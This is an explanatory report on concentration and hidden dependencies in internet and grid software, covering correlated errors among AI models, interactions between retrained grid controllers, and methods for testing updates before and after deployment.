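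The 2020 study compared the same websites in 2016 and 2020 to find out whether their operators had learned from the October 2016 attack on the DNS provider Dyn, which affected 178,000 domains according to Kashaf and colleagues. Kashaf, Zarate and colleagues had called the attack a wake-up call in *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018). The study's first count used a list from December 2016, after the attack, so it missed any site that had already reacted. The table shows how websites' use of DNS providers changed between the two counts.

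| Change between 2016 and 2020 | 100 most popular sites | 100,000 most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| From own servers to a single outside provider | 0% | 10.7% |
| From a single outside provider to own servers | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gave up a backup provider | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Added a backup provider | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Net change in critical dependence | −2.0 points | +4.7 points |

Most sites evidently did not treat the attack as a warning. The researchers revisited the same sites, so they could also see that almost 18 per cent had changed their arrangements, which the net figure of 4.7 points does not show. The changes among the top 100 involve only a few sites and could easily be due to chance.

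The number of sites sharing a provider changed more. In 2016, 80 per cent of the sites were served by 2,705 DNS providers, but by 2020 it took only 54 to serve the same share. The share of sites that critically depended on the three largest providers rose from 29 to 40 per cent. A provider's number of customers makes little difference to an individual site that relies on it alone, but it determines how many sites fail together if the provider fails.

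The share of sites that depended on the three largest certificate authorities rose from 26 to 46 per cent, mostly because encrypted connections, which require certificates, became more common. Among sites with certificates, the share rose only from about 56 to 59 per cent.

Kashaf and colleagues counted websites' indirect dependencies as well as their direct ones, as a propagation-cost calculation does. DNSMadeEasy, a DNS provider, was critical for only 1 per cent of websites directly, but the largest certificate authority, DigiCert, relied on it, which raised the figure to 25 per cent. This probably overstates the danger, because browsers often accept a certificate when they get no response about whether it is still valid. An incorrect response can do more harm, as in 2016, when the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly reported valid certificates as revoked and browsers blocked sites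 such as Dropbox and the Guardian. Stored copies of the incorrect responses prolonged the problem for more than a week.

Computers also store DNS answers for a while, so a site may stay reachable for some visitors after its provider fails, much as a pumping station keeps running until its fuel runs out. The count of critical dependencies does not account for this delay.

Both counts were made from one location on the US East Coast. Kumar (2023) notes that most such studies used one or very few locations, while *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) compares countries and considers whether language, wealth and trading partners explain the differences. Using the same location both times makes the comparison between 2016 and 2020 fairer, but does not make it valid for Asia. The second count may also be out of date, since it is more than six years old and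 the drop from 2,705 providers to 54 took only four years.

### Changes that leave the code alone

A supplier can be critical without appearing in either kind of count. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. The update was a data file that specified what the installed software should look for. CrowdStrike withdrew it in little over an hour, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems that had little in common besides Falcon. Metrics for an airline's booking program would not have included Falcon, because the program's code does not call it, and a visitor to the airline's website could not have detected it either. An inventory of the software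 on each computer, with a note of who can update it remotely, would have revealed this common cause in advance.

AI controllers have a similar division between code and data. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the parameters that determine its decisions usually sit in a separate file. Retraining replaces that file, so the new version can cut load earlier or later than the old one even though every function still calls the same functions. The propagation cost, the static counts and the list of suppliers would then stay the same, and change coupling would register at most one edited file.

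Dynamic coupling could change only if the new decisions sent the surrounding program down different paths, for example by calling the load-cutting routine more often. Counting calls would not reveal a difference if the controller called the routine just as often but cut twice as much load each time. Engineers can confirm that the parameter file is new by comparing it with the old one, but they cannot determine from that comparison whether the grid will behave differently.

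## Similar errors in separately trained AI models

Engineers can test whether two AI controllers behave alike by giving both the same problems. Controllers that make the same mistakes can fail together even if nothing connects them. Suppose two distant utilities use programs from different suppliers to decide how much spare generation to keep ready, and each program keeps too little in 5 per cent of hours. If the errors were independent, both utilities would run short together in about 22 hours a year. If both programs had learned from similar records and always underestimated demand on the same hot nights, the utilities would run short together in 438 hours a year.

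A dependency graph would not show this risk, because neither utility needs anything from the other. The common cause is that their controllers learned similar parameters. Strictly speaking, this is not coupling, since a change in one controller does not alter the other. But neighbouring grids often rely on each other's reserves in an emergency, and those reserves are unavailable if both grids run short at once.

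Software engineers have long faced this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If three programs each fail independently on 10 per cent of inputs, the majority fails on only 2.8 per cent. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) credits Knight and Leveson (1986) with the first large experiment on whether such failures are independent. They often are not, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, though voting may still improve reliability.

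*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the share of the expected improvement that voting delivers. In the example, voting was expected to lower the failure rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent, a drop of 7.2 percentage points. If it lowered the rate only to 6 per cent, it would deliver 4 of those 7.2 points, or 56 per cent of the expected improvement.

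### Two measures of shared errors

Most of the evidence on AI is about large language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same multiple-choice questions. The table shows how two hypothetical models answer ten questions with four options each.

| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | various | correct | correct |
| 6 | C | C | B |
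| 7 | B | D | B |
| 8 | D | A | A |
| 9 | A | C | C |
| 10 | C | B | D |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to questions they both get wrong. Here both models get questions 8, 9 and 10 wrong and give the same answer to two of them, so the rate is 67 per cent. Models that picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time.

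Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp)/(1 − *c*exp).

Here *c*obs is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, and *c*exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂. With *m* options per question,

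*c*exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that they pick the same wrong option. In the table, each model is right on six questions and they agree on seven. *c*exp is therefore 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 0.41, and κ is 0.49. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

If the models had given different wrong answers to questions 8 and 9, the rate of matching errors would be zero, but κ would still be 0.15 because the models mostly got the same questions right.

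The full version of κ replaces each answer with the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Two identical models would then have a κ of 0 if, on every question, they gave the correct option a probability of 70 per cent and each of the other three 10 per cent. κ can therefore rise just because models become more confident. The simpler version used above avoids this problem.

### Results from the leaderboards

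Kim and colleagues used Stanford University's HELM leaderboard and one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The last three rows of the table show how much the rate of matching errors differs for certain pairs of models when the other recorded features are equal.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average rate of matching errors | 42% | 60% |
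| Rate expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

More accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different developers. Twenty models that rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs also made highly correlated errors.

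Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no public statement that the two models are related. A buyer who chose these two suppliers for safety, expecting their models to make different errors, would have gained almost no diversity.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. κ rose with accuracy on two sets of questions. The simpler version of κ also rose, so growing confidence cannot fully explain the increase. κ rose more steeply among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers used similar fine-tuning data.

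They also tested Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. Their figures are more encouraging. An instruction-tuned transformer from the Falcon family had a κ of about 0.17 with a Llama model and 0.16 with a Mistral model, while the Mamba model from the same family had only 0.07 and 0.06. This is a single comparison, so it is weak evidence either way.

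### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models may agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, half easy and half hard, and each gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones right. Even if the models were otherwise independent, κ would be 0.20. When both were wrong, they would still choose the same wrong option a third of the time, but a tempting option, such as the result of forgetting to convert a unit, would raise that rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave a better measure to future work.

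Goel and colleagues reply that difficulty does not explain their trend. They sorted the questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that κ was about the same at every level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is a fair answer to the objection about difficulty, but it does not address the problem of tempting wrong options.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) addresses both. Garg also worked on the 2025 study of matching errors, and the new analysis covers the same two leaderboards. It uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. The researchers treat each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item. After this adjustment, the excess correlation between AI models shrank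 sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That does not settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, because any mistake they all made counted as evidence that the question was hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other developers' models. They conclude that the HELM data are not enough to resolve the issue. In the Hugging Face data, models cluster by developer and family in a way that neither accuracy nor subject matter explains, so some of the similarity there is probably real.

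Faulty answer keys could also make accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions. Two models that each know the right answer half the time, and otherwise guess independently among the wrong options, would give the same answer on 34 per cent of the questions where both were marked wrong. For two models that are right 90 per cent of the time, the figure would be 68 per cent, because both would have answered most of those questions correctly.

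For a grid operator, the cause of shared errors matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If heatwaves are hard for every control program, both utilities will run short of power whichever programs they buy, so they need larger reserves. If the errors come from similar training, using a differently trained program could help.

### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

Controllers act rather than answer questions, so it also matters whether language models act alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented financial markets in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the resulting orders.

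Every competent trader will buy an asset worth $120 if it is trading at $100, so agreement on that trade is not evidence of a shared error. For each model, the researchers therefore fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap between the asset's value and its price. They then calculated the residuals, which are the differences between the model's actual orders and those the line predicted, and measured how strongly each pair of models' residuals were correlated across the scenarios.

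Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, those with higher average scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated residuals. The average score on one such test, together with whether the models shared a developer, explained 58 per cent of the variation in this correlation between pairs. With scores from a second test, the figure was just under half. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself.

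These 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so a single unusual model could produce much of the pattern. The reported p-value of 0.001 is what an ordinary regression would give if the pairs were independent. A safer test would shuffle the ability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the shuffled scores fit as well as the real ones. The finding about developers is weaker still, because the paper lists scores for eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three pairs with the same developer.

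The residuals are not necessarily errors either. Even without the effect of the price gap, they include any shared responses to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues let copies of one model at a time trade alongside random traders. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the model's share of the market grew. But when every copy read the same commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The infrastructure equivalent would be a faulty weather forecast that reaches every controller in a region.

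### The limit to diversification

Combining several models averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose the residuals of *N* models each have a variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term on the right shrinks as *N* grows. The second, ρσ², does not depend on *N*, so it sets a floor on the variance. In the trading experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

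| Models combined | Variance with this correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

An unlimited number of such models would be no steadier than about two independent ones. Ross and colleagues checked the curve by drawing random groups of two to eight from their models. This confirms the arithmetic, but a floor for a hundred models also depends on the other 93 resembling one another as much as these seven do.

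Correlation can rise without raising the floor. Suppose two models share a variance of 0.010 and each has 0.030 of its own random variation. Their correlation is 0.25. If better models had only 0.010 of random variation, the correlation would rise to 0.50, but the floor would still be 0.010. More capable models may therefore be more correlated because they are more consistent. Ross and colleagues accept that capability can affect both ρ and σ², but they report one floor for the whole set of models. Their 21 pairs therefore do not establish that better models raise the floor.

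### Evidence from other models and controllers

These results only give a reason to test grid controllers for the same problem, because a controller does not choose between four options or read analysts' opinions. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) examines smaller models, some of which resemble the programs that forecast electricity demand. The researchers work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in knowing whether many customers' models could fail at once. When different algorithms predicted Californian house prices from the same data, all their errors were positively correlated, and three of the algorithms had pairwise correlations above 0.7. But training on the same data does not always lead to the same mistakes. Among image classifiers, the errors of convolutional networks were only weakly correlated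 with those of other types.

Language models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation must come from events nobody could predict, since two forecasters who correctly gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would make identical errors.

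The closest evidence for infrastructure comes from simulated power grids. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a competition in which programs rearranged a grid's connections to keep it running, and all faced the same test scenarios. In one part of the competition, every program failed in nine scenarios, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In another part, every program failed in seven scenarios, all with a large share of renewable energy. It is unclear how far the programs shared a weakness, because even an ideal controller might have failed in some of these scenarios.

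*Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience* (2026) gives a clearer example. The researchers trained five controllers with the same method, each on a different grid fault, and tested all five on one of those faults. None stabilised the grid, not even the one trained on that fault. In the other four, the units closest to the fault pushed power in the wrong direction 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The researchers blame the training method, which combined what local models had learned but gave 68 per cent of the weight to generators far from the fault. Utilities that bought controllers built with this method could share the weakness even if their training data were entirely different.

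Neither grid study calculates how often pairs of controllers make the same error. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports preliminary results on networks that interpret sensor data for self-driving cars. It warns that engineers cannot assume that the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different data sources.

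### Repeating the measurement at each release

Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track error correlation continuously, since they already have the models' answers. Grid operators could do the same for controllers with a fixed library of scenarios, each specifying demand, weather and equipment faults. They would run every new release through the library in a simulator and record which lines the controller overloaded or how much demand it cut. Two controllers would make the same error if, for example, both overloaded the same line in the same scenario. These tests don't require real failures, so operators could repeat them after each monthly retraining.

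Values from different times are comparable only if the scenarios, the simulator and the definition of an error stay the same. If engineers have to correct the simulator, they should rerun the old AI models, so they need to keep copies. They should also withhold some scenarios from developers, who could otherwise train on them, and remove any scenario in which an optimisation program with full information cannot prevent a failure.

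The measure of difficulty should not change when the controllers do. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) sorts 1,000 scenarios into ten groups by how many actions one simple benchmark program took in each scenario. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) rates a question by the share of other models that answer it correctly. Leaving out the model under test avoids circularity, but the rating still changes whenever the other models do. A grid operator using this method would need a fixed panel of reference controllers. The panel should be as varied as possible, given what Jo and colleagues found when they analysed OpenAI's models alone.

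The rate of matching errors becomes harder to interpret as controllers improve. Suppose two controllers both fail in 50 of 1,000 scenarios and make the same error in 30 of them. The rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 46 to 74. After the next release, both fail in only 20 scenarios and make the same error in 15. The rate has risen to 75 per cent, possibly because the remaining scenarios are the hardest, but the number of shared errors has halved. An operator worried about simultaneous failures should therefore also track shared errors as a proportion of all scenarios, which fell from 3 to 1.5 per cent.

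## A grid controller before and after retraining

Counting shared errors treats each controller as if it worked alone. On connected grids, each controller changes the voltages and flows that the others respond to, so retraining one can make a neighbour's job harder even if the retrained controller does its own job better.

### What AI does in power grids in 2026

Most of the AI used in power grids produces forecasts or advice. The trade publication Utility Dive lists load and weather forecasting, vegetation management, demand response and the coordination of small power sources among current uses. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* adds that operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Forecasts affect equipment indirectly, by influencing the people and programs that operate it.

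AI that acts without waiting for a person seems to work mainly at the edges of the grid. RAND describes programs that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, mentions industrial controllers that run small pre-trained models to balance load or keep equipment in a safe state. CISA lists established and potential uses together, so it does not show how common such controllers are.

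Control-room tools mostly make recommendations to operators. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support that does this in real time. In May 2026 the software company Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced a similar arrangement with the utility National Grid, initially for planning and for mapping outages. The press release describes future work and contains no results.

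Agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps themselves, are mostly still at the research stage. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects in July 2026, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tools that a national laboratory and Amazon Web Services will test in the laboratory's operations centre. In GridMind, a set of research agents from Argonne National Laboratory, language models coordinate the work, but tested conventional software produces all the numerical results.

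It is unclear how often operators update any of these programs. CISA tells them to do so regularly but sets no interval. RAND wants regulators to make power companies report any use of AI, which suggests that nobody has a complete list of the programs, let alone the dates of their updates. Monthly retraining of a grid controller is therefore a plausible but undocumented guess. Language models give a rough comparison. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions within model families, and most of these versions came out two to seven months apart.

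### Two controllers and one line

Suppose two utilities each regulate the voltage at one substation, A or B, and a power line joins the two. One unit of action by either controller raises the voltage at its own substation by 1 and at the other by 0.8. If *u* is a controller's action and *y* is a voltage's deviation from its target, then

*y*A = *u*A + 0.8*u*B and *y*B = 0.8*u*A + *u*B.

Controller B opposes any deviation at its own substation, following the rule *u*B = −*k* *y*B, where the feedback gain *k* is how strongly it reacts. The effect of an action by controller A then follows in three steps.

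1. Controller A acts. If nobody responded, voltage A would rise by *u*A and voltage B by 0.8*u*A.
2. Controller B pushes its own voltage back down. Putting its rule into the second equation gives *u*B = −*k*(0.8*u*A + *u*B), so *u*B = −0.8*k* *u*A/(1 + *k*).
3. This reaction also lowers voltage A, by 0.8 times its size. What remains is *y*A = *u*A[1 − 0.64*k*/(1 + *k*)].

The expression in square brackets is the effective gain of loop A, which is the change in voltage A per unit of action by controller A.

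| Gain of controller B, *k* | Reaction of controller B | Change in voltage A | Change in voltage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited (perfect control) | −0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |

If retraining raises *k* from 1 to 10, the effective gain of loop A falls from 0.68 to 0.42. The line between the substations and the figure of 0.8 stay the same, but controller A now needs 63 per cent more action to achieve the same change in voltage. If its equipment can deliver at most 2 units, the largest deviation it can correct falls from 1.36 to 0.84.

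Engineers at utility B would see only an improvement, because an action by controller A now disturbs their voltage by 0.07 instead of 0.40. But controller B's reaction now has a stronger effect on voltage A. A measure of coupling therefore has to be reported with its direction.

In a neural network, no single parameter corresponds to *k*. Engineers would have to estimate it by changing the voltage slightly and observing the reaction. The estimate might be 1 on a mild day and 10 in a heatwave.

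### Why the relative gain array would miss it

Control engineers have a standard measure of this kind of interaction, the relative gain, which Edgar Bristol introduced in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control* (1966). *On Use of the Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Evaluating the RGA* (2021) defines it as the effect of an action when all other loops are open, meaning that their controllers are not responding, divided by its effect when all other loops are closed and under perfect control.

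In the example, one unit of action by controller A changes voltage A by 1 if controller B is switched off and by 0.36 if controller B is perfect. The relative gain is 1/0.36, or 2.78. For two loops, *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) gives a shortcut that uses only the four effects of actions on outputs. Here the shortcut gives 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8), also 2.78.

For larger systems, engineers put these effects into a matrix **G** and multiply each entry by the matching entry of the transposed inverse of **G**. *On the Relative Gain Array (RGA) with Singular and Rectangular Matrices* (2018) sets out this formula. The two substations give the following array.

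| | Voltage A | Voltage B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2.78 | −1.78 |
| Controller B | −1.78 | 2.78 |

A value of 1 would mean that the other loop makes no difference. A negative value means that closing the other loop would reverse an action's effect, so neither controller should regulate the other's substation. Engineers usually use the array to choose such pairings. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) does so for a cement plant.

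The calculation does not include the gain *k*. The definition assumes perfect control of the other loops, so the array is the same before and after the retraining. The cement-plant study calculates its array at a chosen frequency, which accounts for how quickly the plant itself responds but also leaves out the controllers.

Bristol's array is convenient because it doesn't need the controllers' settings, and a designer often has to pair controllers with outputs before anyone has tuned them. In this example, the array also shows that no positive value of *k* can push the effective gain below 0.36. An engineer might still ignore the warning, because the 2022 paper suggests a threshold of around 12 for a typical controller with two loops.

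To detect the retraining, an analyst can replace perfect control in the definition with the controller actually in use. The ratio is then 1/0.68, or 1.47, before the retraining and 1/0.42, or about 2.4, afterwards. But calculating it requires knowing how the neighbour's controller responds.

It also requires a choice of when to measure. If controller B keeps adjusting until no deviation is left, as some controllers do, the effective gain of loop A always ends at 0.36, whatever controller B's settings. Retraining controller B then changes only how quickly the gain reaches that value. If controller B removes 1 per cent of the remaining deviation each second, an action by controller A keeps 94 per cent of its effect after ten seconds. If controller B removes 10 per cent each second, only 58 per cent remains. An analyst who waited for the voltages to settle would find no change, and so needs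 to measure the response at several times, much as the trading data needed several window lengths.

### Models that learn from other models

Controllers can also affect one another through data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summarises the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model that retrains with one new or altered input may change how it uses all its other inputs. Any program that has learned from the model's output then receives different information from what it learned on.

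Suppose a utility's demand forecast has always been 3 per cent too high, and the owner of a large battery trains a program on it. The program learns to subtract the 3 per cent. The utility then retrains its forecasting model, which removes the error. The battery program keeps subtracting, so on a day when demand reaches 10,000 megawatts it plans for 9,700. The battery is less useful after the forecast improves, until somebody retrains its program too.

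Sculley and colleagues call a program like this one an undeclared consumer if the model's owner doesn't know that it uses the model's output. They also describe hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. In their example, two investment firms have trading models that react to prices both firms affect. Their paper draws on engineering experience and doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

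### Correct answers that an update loses

Machine-learning researchers have measured a narrower problem, the negative flip, which is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that negative flips can disrupt later steps that rely on the model, even if its average performance has improved.

Sheng and Lu counted negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, in five updates of openly available language models, using six sets of questions. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but negative flips affected between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of previously correct answers.

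| Update | Questions | Change in accuracy | Correct before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 points | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +9.2 points | 1,075 | 45 (4.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
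| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

In the first of these updates, the new model correctly answered 520 of the 3,000 questions that the old model had got wrong, but got 274 wrong that the old model had answered correctly. The change in average accuracy reflects only the net gain of 246, though more than three times as many answers changed.

Lucky guesses probably account for many of the losses on multiple-choice questions. Suppose each question had ten options and both models guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer. Even if Qwen2.5 knew everything Qwen2 knew, about 175 correct answers would become wrong, because lucky guesses rarely repeat. Guessing cannot explain the losses in mathematics, where the models had to produce a number. Those losses were small for the Qwen models but large for Mistral's.

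Sheng and Lu also looked for an easily computed warning sign that would predict flips. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the new model's low confidence was a good sign if the analyst already knew that the old answer was right. It ranked a flip above a non-flip 82 to 85 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent. No other sign worked best for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model, and only one trial showed a clear net gain. An operator who wants to know what an update has broken should therefore run both versions on the same cases.

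These percentages come from language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and do not carry over to grids, where a controller may have more or fewer negative flips. A bigger limitation is that flips only measure changes in how well a model does its own task. In the example of the two substations, retraining kept voltage B closer to its target after every action by controller A, so there would be no negative flips, even though controller A had lost more than a third of its effect.

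### Replaying the same disturbances

A before-and-after test therefore has to record what happens to the neighbours. It could run as follows.

1. The operator keeps working copies of the old and new versions and a fixed simulator of the grid, including the neighbours' controllers.
2. Engineers choose a set of disturbances. Some come from records of real faults. Others are small, deliberate changes in each controller's target, repeated in different conditions such as a summer peak or a line out for repair.
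3. They run every disturbance with the old version. For each neighbouring system, they record how far it moves from normal, how soon it begins to move, and how much slack remains, such as unused generating capacity or hours of fuel.
4. They run the same disturbances with the new version from the same starting conditions, and compare the results case by case.
5. They repeat the whole procedure with the new versions that the neighbours plan to install.

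Both versions face the same weather and faults, so neither can explain a difference between them. This is the main advantage over outage records, which take years to reveal a modest change. Retraining the old version on its original data also helps show whether the new data caused the difference. If the two copies trained on the original data affect the neighbours as differently as the old and new versions do, the cause may be randomness in training, though the neighbours would have to cope with the difference either way.

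The fifth step matters because two harmless updates can cause trouble together. Suppose both substations have controllers with the same kind of rule, with gains *k*A and *k*B, and a disturbance raises voltage A by 1. Solving the equations gives

*y*A = (1 + *k*B)/*D* and *y*B = −0.8*k*A/*D*, where *D* = (1 + *k*A)(1 + *k*B) − 0.64*k*A*k*B.

Each controller's action is its gain times the deviation at its substation. The table shows the size of these actions when retraining raises a controller's gain from 1 to 10.

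| Controllers retrained | Action by A | Action by B | Deviation left at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Only B | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Only A | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Both | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.19 |

The controllers push in opposite directions, so after both updates much of their output cancels out. If each can deliver at most 1.5 units, either update passes the test alone, but together they drive controller A to its limit. The deviation left at A would then be 0.37, down from 0.60 before either update, so an engineer who recorded only voltages would report an improvement. An engineer who also recorded slack would see that controller A had no capacity left for the next disturbance.

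With many operators, such interactions may appear only after enough of them have changed. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models a grid in which a growing number of operators use AI. According to RAND, which published the work, performance slipped once that number reached a critical mass, because operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those who had it. Tapia and colleagues say this result requires that operators have few limits on their actions and can make clearly inefficient decisions. Real grid rules exclude many such decisions. The model also covers the adoption of AI rather than its retraining, but it gives a reason to test several updates at once.

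### What the test could get wrong

The simulator may be inaccurate. Suppose it contains a cross-effect of 0.7 between the substations when the true figure is 0.8. It would show loop A's effective gain falling by 0.20 after controller B is retrained, when the real fall is 0.26. Running both versions in the same simulator removes only some of the error. The result would be worse if the simulator left out a neighbour's response. This is a realistic worry because grid companies cannot predict how most data centres will behave in a fault.

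Engineers can check the simulator by replaying a recorded fault with the controller version that was running at the time, but no such record exists for a version that has never controlled the grid. If developers trained the controller in the same simulator, it may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so the test needs a different simulator or some real equipment.

The test also covers only the conditions its designers included. If 1,000 randomly chosen disturbances produce no harmful response, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 0.3 per cent. On a grid with as many outage cascades as Bonneville's, about 478 a year, that rate would mean more than one harmful response a year.

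Faster simulation would help. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER, says that operators now analyse only a few of the possible scenarios and that AI models of the grid can speed up some studies as much as a thousandfold. But a learned simulator has errors of its own, and retraining it between two tests would spoil the comparison.

Neighbours that adapt later are the hardest problem. In the example, utility A might notice that its controller had become less effective and retrain it to react more strongly. Its action would then rise from 0.71 to 1.93 units, months after controller B had passed its test. Human operators adapt too. Nobody can simulate every future response, since even ten utilities with two controller versions each make 1,024 combinations. Repeating the test whenever a neighbour installs a new version is more practical.

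Measurements on the live grid can cover some of these gaps. Running the new version on live data without letting it act shows which decisions it would make, but not how its neighbours would respond. A better check is to change controller A's target by a small, known amount shortly before controller B is updated and again shortly after, and record both voltages for several minutes each time. This measures the effective gain directly, though only for small changes under that day's conditions.

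### Records, sharing and official guidance

CISA already recommends logging an AI system's timestamped inputs and outputs under an identity that distinguishes the system from other machines and users. To compare the controller before and after retraining, operators would also have to record the version number, the minute each version took over, any switch to backup control, and the slack at the time.

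*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's opinion, but regulators are also concerned. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

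Sharing new versions is more sensitive than logging them. Neighbours need to know how a new version will respond, but a supplier may refuse to release the model, and CISA warns that detailed engineering data is valuable to attackers. A trusted third party, such as a regional grid operator, could hold the versions, run the tests and return only the results. Alternatively, utilities could share a table of responses to an agreed set of disturbances. In the example, utility A would need only one number from utility B, the new value of *k*. The tests could also show whether the controllers make the same errors.

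CISA's guidance is voluntary, but it recommends several useful steps. Operators should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, which would reveal some undeclared consumers. They should test AI away from live equipment first, and later with real hardware connected to the simulation. They should also limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement.

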